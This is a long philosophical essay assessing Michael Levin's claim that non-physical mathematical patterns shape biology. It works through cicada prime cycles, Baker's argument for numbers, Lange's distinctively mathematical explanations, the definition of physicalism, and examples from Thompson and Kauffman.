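Levin says that if you keep asking why in physics or biology, "eventually you end up in the math department". One of his examples is the periodical cicada, an insect of the eastern United States. Young cicadas live underground for 13 or 17 years, depending on the species, then nearly all of a brood come up in the same spring, mate and die. Both 13 and 17 are prime. In 2005 the philosopher Alan Baker used these insects to argue that numbers exist, and philosophers have debated the example since.

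### Why 13 and 17 years

Suppose the cicadas have a predator that is common only every fourth year. If a 13-year brood meets it once, they will next meet 52 years later, because 52 is the smallest number that both 4 and 13 divide. A 12-year brood that met the same predator once would meet it every 12 years, which is every time the brood came up. This table gives the years between meetings for other combinations:

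| Cicada cycle | 2-year predator | 3-year predator | 4-year predator | 5-year predator | 6-year predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| 13 years | 26 | 39 | 52 | 65 | 78 |
| 14 years | 14 | 42 | 28 | 70 | 42 |
| 15 years | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| 16 years | 16 | 48 | 16 | 80 | 48 |
| 17 years | 34 | 51 | 68 | 85 | 102 |
| 18 years | 18 | 18 | 36 | 90 | 18 |

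Cycles of $m$ and $n$ years coincide every $mn/\gcd(m,n)$ years, where $\gcd(m,n)$ is the largest number that divides both. A prime number shares no factor above 1 with any smaller number, so a prime cycle coincides with a shorter cycle only every $mn$ years. Fraser (2026), in *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation*, sets out the resulting explanation. Conditions such as soil temperature limit the cicadas to cycles of 12 to 18 years, the predators near them have cycles of every length from 2 to 12 years, and natural selection favours the cicadas that meet predators least often, which are those with cycles of 13 and 17 years.

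A single predator isn't enough for this, since a 15-year brood goes longer without meeting a 4-year predator than a 13-year brood does. But Fraser notes that predators with 2-year and 3-year cycles would be enough. Of the numbers from 12 to 18, only 13 and 17 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3. With only those two predators, though, it wouldn't matter whether a cycle was prime, since a 25-year brood would avoid them equally well.

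There is no direct evidence that such predators existed. As Fraser says, the hypothesis can be judged only by how well it explains the cycles, so its credibility depends on whether anything else explains them too.

One rival explanation applies the same arithmetic to other cicadas instead of predators. In a 2003 passage quoted in Scientific American's *Deciphering the Strange Mathematics of Cicadas*, Cox and Carlton argue that hybrids between cicadas with different cycles would often come up in the wrong year. Periodical cicadas survive by coming up in such numbers that predators can't eat them all, and a hybrid that comes up alone lacks that protection. Broods with 13-year and 17-year cycles can interbreed only once in 221 years, while 12-year and 18-year broods could do so every 36 years.

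But 14-year and 15-year broods would coincide only every 210 years, and neither number is prime. Prime cycles would have had a clear advantage only if there were many other cycles to avoid. *Allee effect in the selection for prime-numbered cycles in periodical cicadas* (2009) reports that selection favoured prime cycles in a computer model where cycles of 10 to 20 years competed. The model does not show whether all those cycles ever existed together in nature.

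The entomologist Teiji Sota gives a different kind of account in *Life-cycle control of 13- and 17-year periodical cicadas* (2022). Sota suggests that a nymph can become an adult only after reaching a critical weight, and that an internal clock lets it start the change only every fourth year. It emerges a year later, so the possible ages at emergence are 9, 13, 17 and 21. Nymphs of the 13-year species grow faster and usually reach the critical weight by year 12, while those of the 17-year species usually reach it by year 16.

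The main evidence for a four-year clock comes from cicadas that come up in the wrong year. Observers have found off-schedule cicadas in numbers large enough to sing in chorus only when they emerged four years early or late. Among 839 historical records from Ohio, 22 describe emergences four years early and seven describe emergences one year late. Sota also lists other species with long cycles, including cicadas with cycles of 4 and 8 years, a millipede with a cycle of 8 and a shrub with a cycle of 6. None of these cycle lengths is prime. But nobody has found the clock or knows how any organism counts more than two years.

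Sota's hypothesis concerns the mechanism, so it and one of the others could both be true. Of the four possible ages, 9 and 21 are multiples of 3, so a predator with a 3-year cycle could have met those broods every time they emerged. But the climate might also have eliminated these two cycles, because they are the shortest and longest. If two of the four had survived for reasons unrelated to prime numbers, and each pair was equally likely, the chance that both were prime would still be one in six. The prime-number explanation may be correct, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its popularity among philosophers suggests.

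### Honeycomb and strawberries

Honeybees build wax cells that are hexagonal in cross-section. Triangles and squares would also fill a flat surface without gaps, but they need more wall. For cells of area 1 that share walls with their neighbours, the wall length per cell is about 2.28 for triangles, 2 for squares and 1.86 for hexagons. Thomas Hales proved in 1999 that no way of dividing a plane into equal areas, however irregular, needs less wall than hexagons. If saving wax helps bees, selection should therefore favour those that build hexagons.

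Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, argues that the explanations about honeycombs and about cicadas and their predators are both ordinary causal explanations. Both use mathematics to help describe what selection did in the past. Hales's theorem doesn't fit the whole cell, because in three dimensions the cells of a honeycomb are not quite the most economical shape. Lange suggests that no bees may ever have had the nervous system to build the best shape, or that it may have put them at too great a disadvantage in other ways.

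Hales's theorem gives a different kind of explanation for a narrower fact, that no bee has ever divided a flat comb into equal cells with less wall than hexagons need. The theorem proves that no such division is possible, which explains the fact completely, regardless of the history of bees.

In Lange's simplest example, a mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, and fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Lange accepts that the number of strawberries was among the causes of her failure, since she would have succeeded with 24. But he says the number explains her failure by making success impossible, not by being a cause. This impossibility is stronger than any a law of nature could produce, because she would fail even if the laws were different.

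Someone might object that the explanation depends on physics, because the strawberries have to stay in existence while she hands them out. Lange answers that anyone asking the question already assumes this. If a strawberry appeared from nowhere halfway through, she would no longer be sharing out 23. Similarly, anyone asking about the ring of genes assumes that the genes keep following their rules.

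### Baker's argument that numbers exist

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in mathematical objects because science can't do without them. Critics pointed out that scientists also rely on frictionless slopes, which nobody believes in. Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Explanation in Science*, therefore limits the argument to things that help to explain:

1. If our best science can't explain something without referring to a certain kind of thing, we should believe that things of that kind exist.
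2. Our best science can't explain some physical facts without referring to mathematical objects.
3. So we should believe in mathematical objects.

According to the argument, we should believe in numbers for the same reason physicists believe in electrons, which is that they explain things. Baker supports premise 2 with the cicadas. Bangu (2006) objected that this begs the question against people who deny that numbers exist. They can agree that a brood comes up every 13 years, but they won't accept "the number of years is prime" as literally true, so they have nothing for the numbers to explain. However, we can restate the fact without mentioning numbers as objects, by saying that nobody can divide the cycle into equal shorter cycles of two or more whole years each.

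If we can restate the fact, perhaps we can also restate the explanation. The philosopher Juha Saatsi suggested replacing the theorem about primes with a fact about time. Among periods of 14 to 18 years, the 17-year period coincides least often with others, which we could check by laying sticks of different lengths end to end. Baker replies that each set of sticks covers only one range of lengths, so it doesn't help us predict the cycles of other species. Also, if we explain the 13 years with one set and the 17 years with another, it remains a coincidence that both numbers are prime.

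This is a good reply to the sticks example, but Saatsi has a better argument. Saatsi (2014), in *On the 'Indispensable Explanatory Role' of Mathematics*, grants for the sake of argument that we can't do without the mathematics, and distinguishes two roles it might have. Something has a *thick* explanatory role if the outcome depends on it, and a *thin* one if it only helps us to represent or grasp what the outcome depends on. The cicadas' survival depends on when their predators are around. Number theory may be the only way we can see the general pattern in this, but that is a thin role and gives us no reason to believe in numbers as objects. Knowles and Saatsi (2021), in *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, add that mathematics makes an explanation more general only by making facts about physical dependence easier for "creatures like us" to reason with.

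Baker has since described a less obvious case in *Mathematical Spandrels*. Both cycle lengths are sums of two squares, since $13 = 4 + 9$ and $17 = 1 + 16$. Presumably selection never favoured sums of squares, so this property is a by-product of selection, which biologists sometimes call a spandrel. According to an old theorem that Fermat stated, every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. On Sota's hypothesis, every possible cycle length leaves that remainder, so any prime cycle length must be a sum of two squares.

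The theorem does explain this, and nothing in the biology of cicadas would. But Saatsi's distinction applies here too. We can arrange 13 pebbles as a square of four and a square of nine, and we can use Fermat's theorem to work out which other collections of pebbles we could arrange like this. The theorem is a fact about pebbles and years as much as about numbers. Premise 1 is convincing for electrons because a screen lights up only where electrons hit it. Baker would have to show that cicadas depend on numbers in some comparable way.

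### Which way the explanation runs

*The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* (Craver and Povich, 2017) shows that Lange's account has the same problem with direction that the flagpole example raised for Hempel's. Suppose a mother has shared all her strawberries equally among three children. Since 3 doesn't divide 23, it follows that she didn't have 23 strawberries. But this doesn't explain why she didn't have 23. The explanation is presumably how many she picked or bought.

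Another of Lange's examples is the town of Königsberg, where in 1735 nobody could find a walk that crossed each of the seven bridges exactly once. Each time a walker passes through a piece of land, they use two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the places where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number. In Königsberg, all four pieces of land had an odd number of bridges, which explains why every attempt failed. If somebody had found such a walk in another town, we could deduce that at most two of its pieces of land had an odd number of bridges, but the walk wouldn't explain why the town had built its bridges that way.

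The mathematics is the same in both directions, so it can't make only one of them explanatory. Craver and Povich think the direction comes from ordinary facts about the world, such as that the pile of strawberries is the source of each child's share. Lange answers that in a real explanation, the physical fact we start from is part of what defines the task. Sharing out 23 strawberries is a different task from sharing out 24. *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* objects that this notion is too obscure to rule out the reversed cases unless we stipulate that it does.

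Fraser makes the same objection using the example of a town where it is possible to cross every bridge once. Any change that made this walk impossible would give the town a different arrangement of bridges. The possibility of the walk therefore seems to help define the arrangement, but it doesn't explain why the bridges are arranged that way.

Fraser proposes that mathematics shows that two facts about the same situation must occur together. If we already know what one of them depends on, we learn that the other depends on the same things. For example, we know that the number of bridges at each piece of land depends on where the town put them. The theorem shows that this number and the failure of the walks go together, so the failure also depends on where the town put the bridges. In the ring of genes, the number of reversals and the lack of a steady state both depend on how the genes are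 connected.

This proposal explains why the mathematics matters. It also explains the direction, because everything the outcome depends on is physical. Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that Lange's examples are really causal explanations. That seems too strong for the strawberries, because no information about causes would explain why every possible method fails. Still, none of these explanations requires a number, such as 23, to act on physical objects.

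### How anyone could know about numbers

If Baker is right and numbers exist outside space and time, it is hard to see how we know anything about them. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this problem in 1973. We know about frogs because light from them reaches our eyes, and about electrons because they leave traces in detectors, but numbers reflect no light and leave no traces. If all our beliefs about numbers were false, it isn't clear how we would find out.

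Benacerraf assumed that knowing about something requires a causal connection to it, and many philosophers now reject that assumption. Hartry Field later restated the problem without it. Mathematicians mostly believe true things about numbers, and if numbers are objects that have no effects on anyone, the match between those beliefs and the facts needs an explanation.

People knew that 13 was prime long before anyone used it to explain a cicada's cycle. They had found that nobody can arrange 13 pebbles in equal rows, except as a single row or a single column. This counts against one answer Baker could give, that we know about numbers by inferring the best explanation of things like cicada cycles. Someone who thinks mathematics studies what follows from definitions and rules has less to explain, because we can find out what follows by reasoning. We learned about the ring of genes that way,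 without perceiving anything outside the physical world.

Levin thinks mathematical facts do affect the physical world, including our brains, so he might seem to have a better answer than Baker.

### Levin's argument against physicalism

Levin's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Once we accept some basic assumptions of logic or set theory, we have no choice about facts such as the value of $e$, which is about 2.718.
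2. Some physical and biological facts have their explanation in such mathematical facts.
3. Nothing anyone could do in the physical world would change the mathematical facts, and neither would different physical constants at the Big Bang.
4. If the mathematical facts had been different, physics and biology would have been different.
5. So influence runs from mathematics to the physical world and not back.
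6. So physicalism is false.

Premise 1 is correct, and so is premise 2 if it means that we need mathematics to explain some physical facts, as with the strawberries. Premise 3 is true, but it is true of every necessary truth. No change to the physical constants would produce a married bachelor either, and we don't conclude that something outside the physical world stops bachelors from marrying. So the argument depends on premise 4.

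Radioactive decay shows what premise 4 involves. If the atoms of a substance decay at a rate $\lambda$, then out of $N_0$ atoms the number left after a time $t$ is, on average,

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

After a time $1/\lambda$, a fraction $1/e$ of the atoms remains, which is about 37 per cent. It is tempting to say that if $e$ had been 3, only a third would have remained. But $e$ is the sum of a series, and we can compare it with a simpler one:

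$$e = 1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{24} + \cdots \;<\; 1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots = 3$$

From the fourth term on, every term on the left is smaller than the matching term on the right. To suppose that $e$ is 3, we would have to suppose something like a sixth being no smaller than a quarter. Nobody knows what atoms would do then, because working it out would require the arithmetic we have contradicted. If we only mean that people might have used the letter $e$ for the number 3, atoms would decay exactly as they do now.

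On the standard theory of counterfactuals, which Lewis helped develop, a statement about what would have happened is true whenever its "if" clause is impossible. So "If $e$ had been 3, physics would have been different" is true, but so is "If $e$ had been 3, physics would have been the same". We therefore can't infer anything about influence from premise 4.

Some philosophers want a theory on which these statements can be false. Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley suggest that we can suppose 13 is not prime if we also stipulate what stays the same, for instance that 13 still measures the cicadas' cycle. The cicadas would then have evolved a different cycle. Fraser replies that stipulations can't establish that one thing depends on another. Suppose someone's shoes and shirt are both red, and we stipulate that they must always match. The shoes would then have been blue if the shirt had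 been blue, but the colour of the shoes doesn't depend on the shirt. Fraser also asks whether a number with different factors would still be 13 or a different number.

### Two definitions of cause

Levin accepts that numbers don't push things around like billiard balls, but in the Substack post *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he says that mathematical patterns are causes under two other definitions. On the first, A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why we got B and not C. On the second, which he credits to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, A causes B if changing A would have changed B.

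The first definition makes causation depend on who is looking for an explanation, which Levin regards as an advantage. But it doesn't obviously give him the result he wants. Suppose we ask why the mother failed on Monday, when she had 23 strawberries, and succeeded on Tuesday, when she had 24. The fact that 3 doesn't divide 23 was also true on Tuesday. The number of strawberries changed, so that change is at least part of any explanation of the different outcomes. We also need the arithmetic to see why the change mattered. If needing it is enough to make it a cause, then "mathematics causes physical events" means little more than "we need mathematics to explain physical events", and Saatsi could agree with that.

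The second definition fits the patterns even less well. Pearl's theory, like Woodward's, is about interventions, in which someone changes one thing and sees what happens to another. Levin's own premise 3 is that nobody can change the value of $e$. We can only change which mathematical facts apply to a situation, by adding a strawberry or rewiring a gene, and those are physical changes.

The same goes for Levin's claim that an algorithm is a non-physical thing that controls how electrons flow through a computer. When programmers change a program, they change what the electrons do by altering the physical state of the computer's memory, so that the machine runs a different algorithm. The algorithms themselves, if they are abstract objects, do not change.

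This also removes the answer Levin seemed to have for Benacerraf. We can learn about a frog from the light it reflects because that light would have been different if the frog had been somewhere else. A mathematical fact could never have been different, so we couldn't learn from any signal which way it had turned out.

### What physicalism says about numbers

Philosophers usually define physicalism by comparing possible worlds. In a version that Frank Jackson developed, physicalism is true if every world that is physically just like ours, with nothing extra added, is like ours in every other respect. The value of $e$ is the same in every possible world, so it is the same in every world physically like ours. Physicalism in this sense is therefore trivially compatible with every necessary truth, including all of mathematics.

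Some philosophers think this makes the definition too weak, because it would also be compatible with a non-physical god that existed necessarily. Someone might prefer to define physicalism as the view that everything that exists is physical. Levin's conclusion would then follow if numbers exist and are not physical. The fact that physics can't change $e$ doesn't show that numbers exist, so he would need an argument like Baker's.

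To refute the usual kind of physicalism, Levin would need two physically identical worlds that differ in some other way, such as in what their frogs can feel. Necessary truths can't make that difference, because they are the same in both worlds. Levin does say that the patterns in his space may change, and that some of them may be kinds of minds. Patterns that could have been different might distinguish two such worlds. But the argument from $e$ doesn't support the existence of such patterns, since it relies on the fact that $e$ could not have been different.

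### Necessity within a structure

In August 2026 the computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic replied to Levin that even if certain consequences follow necessarily from a mathematical structure, the structure needn't exist independently of anyone who thinks about it. Once we have defined prime numbers, nobody can decide that 13 isn't one, but this doesn't show that 13 exists apart from nature.

Her view, which she calls Cognitive Platonism, is that nature has regularities whether or not anyone notices them. People and other thinking creatures encounter these regularities, describe them more and more abstractly, and then discover consequences they hadn't foreseen. For example, people found $\pi$ by measuring circular objects, and Jacob Bernoulli found $e$ while working on compound interest. Both numbers later turned up in parts of mathematics unrelated to circular objects or compound interest.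 She admits that a Platonist can describe the same history as the gradual discovery of something that was there all along.

Her example of Pythagoras's theorem is more helpful. In Euclid's geometry, the squares of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle must add up to the square of the longest. For centuries people took this to be a necessary truth about the space we live in. Then mathematicians worked out consistent geometries in which it doesn't hold in general, and whether it holds exactly in physical space became a question for measurement. The theorem is still necessarily true in Euclid's geometry, but that never guaranteed that the physical world fitted that geometry.

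Dodig-Crnkovic claims to have shown that we don't need a separate realm to account for mathematical necessity or discovery, not that no such realm exists. That seems right, but her own view has trouble with structures that may have no example in nature, such as some of the larger infinities. She can say that people build these by extending ideas they got from physical things, but then it is less clear that their discoveries about these structures are facts about nature. This doesn't matter for the strawberries and the genes, because in both cases the structure is in the physical arrangement.

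## Levin's proposal of an ordered space of patterns

Levin wants his space of patterns to contain much more than facts about primes and triangles. He set out the theory in the 2025 preprint *Ingressing Minds* and has added to it since in talks and online posts. It makes three main claims:

1. Non-physical patterns influence what happens in the physical world.
2. Some of these patterns are kinds of minds.
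3. The patterns form an ordered space, which scientists can map.

These claims can be true or false separately. Mathematical facts might shape bodies even if none of the patterns is a mind. The forms that cells can take might also fall into a neat order for purely physical reasons, as the chemical elements do, so finding such an order would not show that anything non-physical is involved.

### Pointers and ingression

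In programming, a pointer is a small piece of data that gives the address of other data in a computer's memory, so a few bytes can lead to a whole film. Levin uses *pointer* for any physical system that he thinks gives access to a pattern in the Platonic space, including cells, embryos, robots and simple machines. He also calls these systems interfaces, and compares brains and bodies to "thin clients", terminals that rely on a distant server for most of their computing.

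*Ingression* is the entry of a pattern into the physical world through a pointer. The word comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that the world consists of momentary events and that timeless possibilities enter into them. In Footnotes2Plato's *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*, the philosopher Matthew Segall restates Levin's theory in Whitehead's terms, in which events select some of the possibilities and make them actual. Levin gives the patterns a more active role, suggesting that they are "under positive pressure" and so show up as soon as someone builds a suitable interface.

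Levin often illustrates pointers with the Halley plot. Halley's method solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. If a computer starts the method from every point of a plane and colours each point according to how the guesses behave, a very short formula produces an intricate picture. Levin says that if the formula were a compressed copy of the picture, the compression would be "insane", so he calls the formula a pointer to a mathematical object instead.

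But a short program that prints a picture is a compressed description of it, however intricate the picture looks. The formula also differs from a computer's pointer to a film in one important way: deleting the film leaves the pointer leading nowhere, while nobody knows of anything they could delete that would leave the formula without its picture.

### Minds as patterns

Levin thinks the mind is related to the brain in the same way that mathematics is related to physics. Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* describes his theory as one in which brains do not generate consciousness by themselves. On his Substack, mlevin77, Levin suggests that consciousness is the view from the Platonic space into the physical world. He adds that we are the patterns, not the bodies they enter.

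Levin's proposal is a form of dualism, and it faces the objection that Elisabeth of Bohemia raised in 1643 when she asked Descartes how a mind that isn't physical could move a body. Levin answers that we have had the same problem since Pythagoras, because mathematical facts aren't physical either, yet they help determine what happens. He thinks that if mathematics can do this without violating the conservation of energy, a mind can too.

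The comparison doesn't answer Elisabeth. The fact that 3 doesn't divide 23 needs no energy to prevent the mother from dividing her strawberries equally, because it holds at every moment whatever she does. But a mind that raises an arm at noon and not at one o'clock has to make a difference at noon. Levin could say that the mind is a fixed pattern too, and that the state of the brain determines when it applies, just as the number of strawberries determines which fact of arithmetic applies. That would avoid any conflict with physics, but the state of the brain would then determine everything the arm does, and a physicalist could accept the whole account.

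### What Levin marks as an assumption

Levin doesn't put all his claims forward with the same confidence. In his short talk, Levin colours the parts he considers settled green and the optional part blue, before going on to what he calls wilder suggestions. Taken together with the longer talk, it gives roughly this picture:

| Claim | How Levin presents it |
|---|---|
| Mathematical facts help to explain physical ones, and nothing physical can change them | "Pretty hard to argue with" |
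| Physicalism is false | A conclusion from those facts |
| The patterns form an ordered space | An assumption that nobody has to accept |
| The space also contains kinds of minds | An empirical claim, for experiments to settle |
| The patterns change and interact with one another | A suspicion, without evidence so far |
| Something gives the space its structure | A question he has no idea how to answer |

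Levin calls his claim that the space contains minds sceptical, because it doesn't assume that the space contains only mathematics. But the theory needs a reason to think that minds are there, and not ruling them out doesn't provide one.

Levin is also more cautious about the biology than some of his readers. He tells Resnik on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast that he isn't trying to argue for Platonism from the existence of xenobots, which would be "really hard", and that he expects the strongest evidence to come from very simple programs. He also doesn't think that goal-directed growth requires a Platonic space. A tissue can correct its errors until it reaches a set point, as a thermostat does, and a biologist can study this without any unusual metaphysics. So the newt's kidney, which comes out the same whether its cells are large or small, isn't evidence for the theory even by Levin's standards.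 He proposes the space to explain set points that selection did not produce.

### The third angle and the logic gate

Levin says that evolution gets more out of these patterns than it puts in, and calls the extra a "free lunch". Suppose evolution needs a triangle of a particular shape. It may spend many generations getting the first angle right and many more on the second, but the third needs no work, because the angles $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ of a flat triangle satisfy

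$$\gamma = 180^\circ - \alpha - \beta$$

The third angle of a triangle needs no search because the other two determine it. This can make the search much smaller. There are more than five million ways to pick three whole numbers of degrees from 1 to 178, but only 15,931 of them add up to 180. Searching all five million would mostly mean checking combinations that cannot form a triangle.

The properties an organism gets without having to produce them separately also depend on the physical situation. On a globe, two angles of a triangle don't determine the third, because a triangle with two right angles on the equator can have any angle at the pole. An organism that grew triangles on such a surface would have to get the third angle right as well.

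Levin's other main example is the voltage-gated ion channel, a protein that lets charged atoms through a cell's membrane only at certain voltages across the membrane. A voltage therefore controls a current, as in a transistor, and a few transistors can make a logic gate. Once evolution has produced these channels, the properties of logic gates do not have to evolve separately. One of these properties is that NAND gates can be combined to make any other logic gate.

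A gate with two inputs is either on or off for each of the four combinations of on and off inputs, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible gates. NAND is off when both inputs are on, and on otherwise. If we send the same signal to both inputs, NAND reverses it. If we reverse the output of a NAND, we get a gate that is on only when both inputs are on. If we instead reverse both inputs before they reach the NAND, we get a gate that is on when at least one input is on. These three operations are enough to build every other gate, so a cell with enough NANDs could in principle compute anything a logic circuit can.

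NOR, which is on only when both inputs are off, is the only other gate that can do this by itself. If every gate in a circuit is on when both its inputs are on, then every gate stays on when all the incoming signals are on. A gate that can be used to build all the others must therefore be off when both inputs are on and, for the matching reason, on when both are off. Four of the sixteen gates meet these conditions. Two of them reverse one input and ignore the other, so a circuit made from either one can't combine two signals, which leaves only NAND and NOR.

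Levin is right that evolution doesn't have to produce this fact about NAND. But it still has to produce the ion channels and connect them usefully, and most of the work of building a computer is in the connections. The proof is also complete without an explanation of how ion channels get access to the fact.

### Thompson and Kauffman

Biologists were looking for order of this kind long before Levin. In *On Growth and Form* (1917), the Scottish zoologist D'Arcy Thompson complained that his colleagues credited natural selection with shapes that physical forces produce, such as those of cells packed together like soap bubbles. In his best-known drawings, he put a fish on a square grid and distorted the grid. One smooth distortion turns a porcupine fish into something very like an ocean sunfish, changing the fins, head and tail together.

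A simple change turns one of Thompson's fish into another, which makes them neighbours in the way Levin wants patterns to be. But Thompson already knew the sunfish's shape when he drew the second grid, so his method describes how two known animals are related. It doesn't tell us which of the countless other distortions would produce a viable fish. He also looked for the causes in growth and physical forces, not in a separate realm. Levin's group still draws on him, and the Levin Lab's *Preprints* includes a 2026 paper called *On Growth and Form, and Function*.

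Stuart Kauffman, an American theoretical biologist, came closer to a general law. In the 1960s he simulated randomly wired networks of genes, each either on or off. Each gene receives signals from a fixed number of genes and responds to them by a randomly chosen rule. If every gene in a network of a hundred receives signals from all of them, the network typically goes through hundreds of trillions of states before it repeats. When each gene received signals from only two genes, the networks quickly settled into short cycles. Kauffman later called this "order for free", because no selection had produced it.

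A rough calculation shows why the number of inputs matters so much. Switch one gene to the opposite state. It sends signals to $K$ genes on average, and a random rule gives each of those an even chance of responding differently. After one step about $K/2$ genes differ from what they would have been, and after $t$ steps, while the number is still small compared with the network, about

$$\left(\frac{K}{2}\right)^t$$

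With three inputs per gene, one change grows to about 58 changes after ten steps. With one input, it almost always dies out. Two inputs is the borderline, where changes neither grow nor shrink in number on average.

Kauffman suggested that each cycle might correspond to a type of cell, since the number of cycles in his simulations seemed to rise with the number of genes in about the same way as the number of cell types does across species. That suggestion hasn't held up, because Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved in 2003 that the number of cycles grows much faster than Kauffman had thought. The calculation about spreading changes is still correct, and it applies even to networks that nobody has built. It gives Levin a very good example of order that people can study systematically and that follows from how many connections each gene has, rather than from selection.

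### Resnik's milder version

Resnik thinks scientists will take the idea more seriously if it requires them to accept less. In his version, mathematics explains living things by limiting what they can do and by creating a space of possibilities that evolution can explore. Prime numbers, for example, gave the cicadas a way to avoid predators. Biology also limits the options, since an insect presumably can't wait 73 years to breed, even though 73 is prime.

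Resnik offers eyes and wings as further cases. Octopus and mammal eyes are very similar although they evolved separately, and he wonders whether the mathematics of lenses is part of the reason. He grants that physics may fully explain wings. Levin goes further, suggesting that some patterns recur because they are in some sense "attracted" to bodies through which they can have an effect.

Levin also thinks that biologists pay too much attention to the limits mathematics sets and too little to what it makes possible. He describes physics as the study of things that the patterns constrain, and biology as the study of things that exploit them. But the same mathematical fact can both constrain a system and be useful to it. A ring of genes with an odd number of reversals has no steady state. Because of this limit, it must keep changing, so a cell may be able to use it as a clock. The mathematics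 is useful to the cell only through this limit. In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built a ring of three genes in bacteria, each of which switched off the next, and the bacteria glowed and dimmed in a repeating rhythm.

Most of Resnik's version doesn't need Levin's first claim, except in the sense that we need mathematics to explain some physical facts. The same is true of Dodig-Crnkovic's *Platonic Space as Cognitive Construct* (2025), which treats form as a constraint rather than a fixed blueprint. At one point Resnik makes the bolder suggestion that cells seem to get information "from somewhere else". But a mathematical truth couldn't have been otherwise, so its probability is 1 and it carries no bits of information. A person can still learn something by working it out, but the genes in a ring keep switching without working anything out.

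He also suggests that biologists could describe the possible shapes of a body as one mathematical space and the possible electrical states of its tissues as another, then find out which regions of the two correspond. If they succeeded, they could study the shapes to predict the electrical states, and the electrical states to predict what the organism will do. This would be the kind of map Levin wants, and a physicalist could help make it.

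### Patterns that change

Levin says he isn't following Plato closely and doesn't believe the forms are permanent and unchanging. He suspects they interact with one another in their own space, in something like a chemistry. Sympathetic readers have encouraged him in this direction. Footnotes2Plato's *The Return of Form in Biology* (2025) warns against a rigid Platonism in which perfect originals stamp themselves on matter.

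The suggestion that patterns can change fits badly with the rest of Levin's theory. His argument for a non-physical space starts from truths that could not have been different, such as the value of $e$, so it does not support the existence of changeable patterns.

Mathematics contains change in one unproblematic sense. The glider's position differs from one step to the next, although the complete series of steps is as fixed as the value of $e$. Levin could say that his active patterns change in this sense, and that a mind is a very complicated series of steps. He would then have to give up the idea that the patterns do anything in their own space, because the glider's position at step four million doesn't depend on anything happening in such a space.

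If Levin means that the patterns really do change, the space needs something like time, and he says he doesn't know how to handle time in this case. The claim also needs evidence, which he agrees he doesn't yet have. He has suggested that even mathematical objects may be less passive than they look, and he plans to try behavioural tests on them. It is hard to see what such a test could find, because an experimenter can work out what follows from a definition, or change the definition, but neither would show a number responding.

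### Why this pointer and that pattern

So far, nobody has derived an ability of any cell or machine from the structure of the space. Levin wants a theory that predicts what a new construct will do, but he says of the minds that may come through new interfaces that "we are not good at predicting them whatsoever". He doesn't know whether the patterns lie close together or far apart. He says there is a way to measure how closely they are related, but he hasn't said what it is. A xenobot, for example, can swim in circles or patrol back and forth. There is no map of the space until somebody can say how near those two patterns are to each other and what lies between them.

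This may only mean that the work has just begun. Chemists collected facts about the elements for a long time before anyone arranged them in a table. But chemists could order the elements by atomic weight, and rings of genes can be ordered by the number of reversals. Levin hasn't yet proposed a quantity for ordering behaviours.

A deeper difficulty is explaining why a particular pointer reaches a particular pattern, for example why a ball of frog skin gives access to swimming and not to burrowing or lying still. One answer is that swimming follows from the kind of cells in the ball and the way they are stuck together. If so, we can find out what the ball will do by studying the cells, and saying that it also points to a pattern of swimming adds nothing.

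The other answer is that some further principle connects kinds of bodies with patterns. The theory would then be more than new terminology. But the principle would resemble the laws by which Broad connected the structure of ammonia to its smell. If each kind of body needed its own connection, Levin would have a long list of brute facts, and he objects to emergence because he thinks it leaves us with such a list.

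Levin replies that the purpose of the research is to find the principle. He wants to build many interfaces, see what comes through each, and infer the rule that connects them. This is a sensible approach. Newton's law of gravity was an enormous advance even though he never explained how gravity reaches across empty space. It did, however, state how the force between any two bodies changes with their masses and the distance between them. Levin needs a comparable rule for bodies and patterns, but so far he has only claimed that one exists.

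### Possibilities that nobody can list

Kauffman's views have changed a lot since his early work on networks. In 2012 he argued with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil that nobody can say in advance what living things might come to do. Someone who studies a planet knows beforehand that its position and velocity matter, and can use a law to calculate how they will change. In evolution, they argued, the things that matter change as new functions appear.

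One of their examples is the swim bladder, a bag of gas that many fish use to control their depth. Kauffman takes it to have evolved from a lung. A biologist who knew every cell of the early lung would have had no particular reason to list depth control among its possible uses. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in one, which nothing could have done before. Similarly, Kauffman thinks that we can always add another use for a screwdriver and that there is no procedure for listing them all.

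In *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences*, Garte, Marshall and Kauffman (2025) argue on similar grounds that set theory can't capture the creativity of evolution, and that biology goes beyond the limits of computation and needs new formalisms, which may not be strictly mathematical. *The historical nature of biological complexity* takes the more moderate view that mathematics has worked very well in biology wherever researchers could isolate a problem from its surroundings, but loses its effectiveness where a phenomenon is the product of one particular history.

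If Kauffman and Longo are right, no map of the space could be complete. That doesn't mean there is no order in it. Computer programs provide an exact example. We can list all programs, starting with the shortest, but no program can list all and only those that give a whole number as an answer for every whole number they receive. Suppose there were such a list, $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and so on. Then we could write a program $q$ that finds the $n$th program on the list, runs it on the number $n$, and adds one:

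$$q(n) = p_n(n) + 1$$

This program always gives an answer, so it should be on the list, say in place $k$. But then $q(k)$ would have to equal $q(k) + 1$, which is impossible.

Each program either always gives an answer or sometimes fails to. No procedure can list all and only the programs that always do, but mathematicians have proved many general facts about them. A collection can therefore be orderly even if no procedure can list its members. This kind of result allows for mapping "key regions" of the space, as Levin describes in his preprint.

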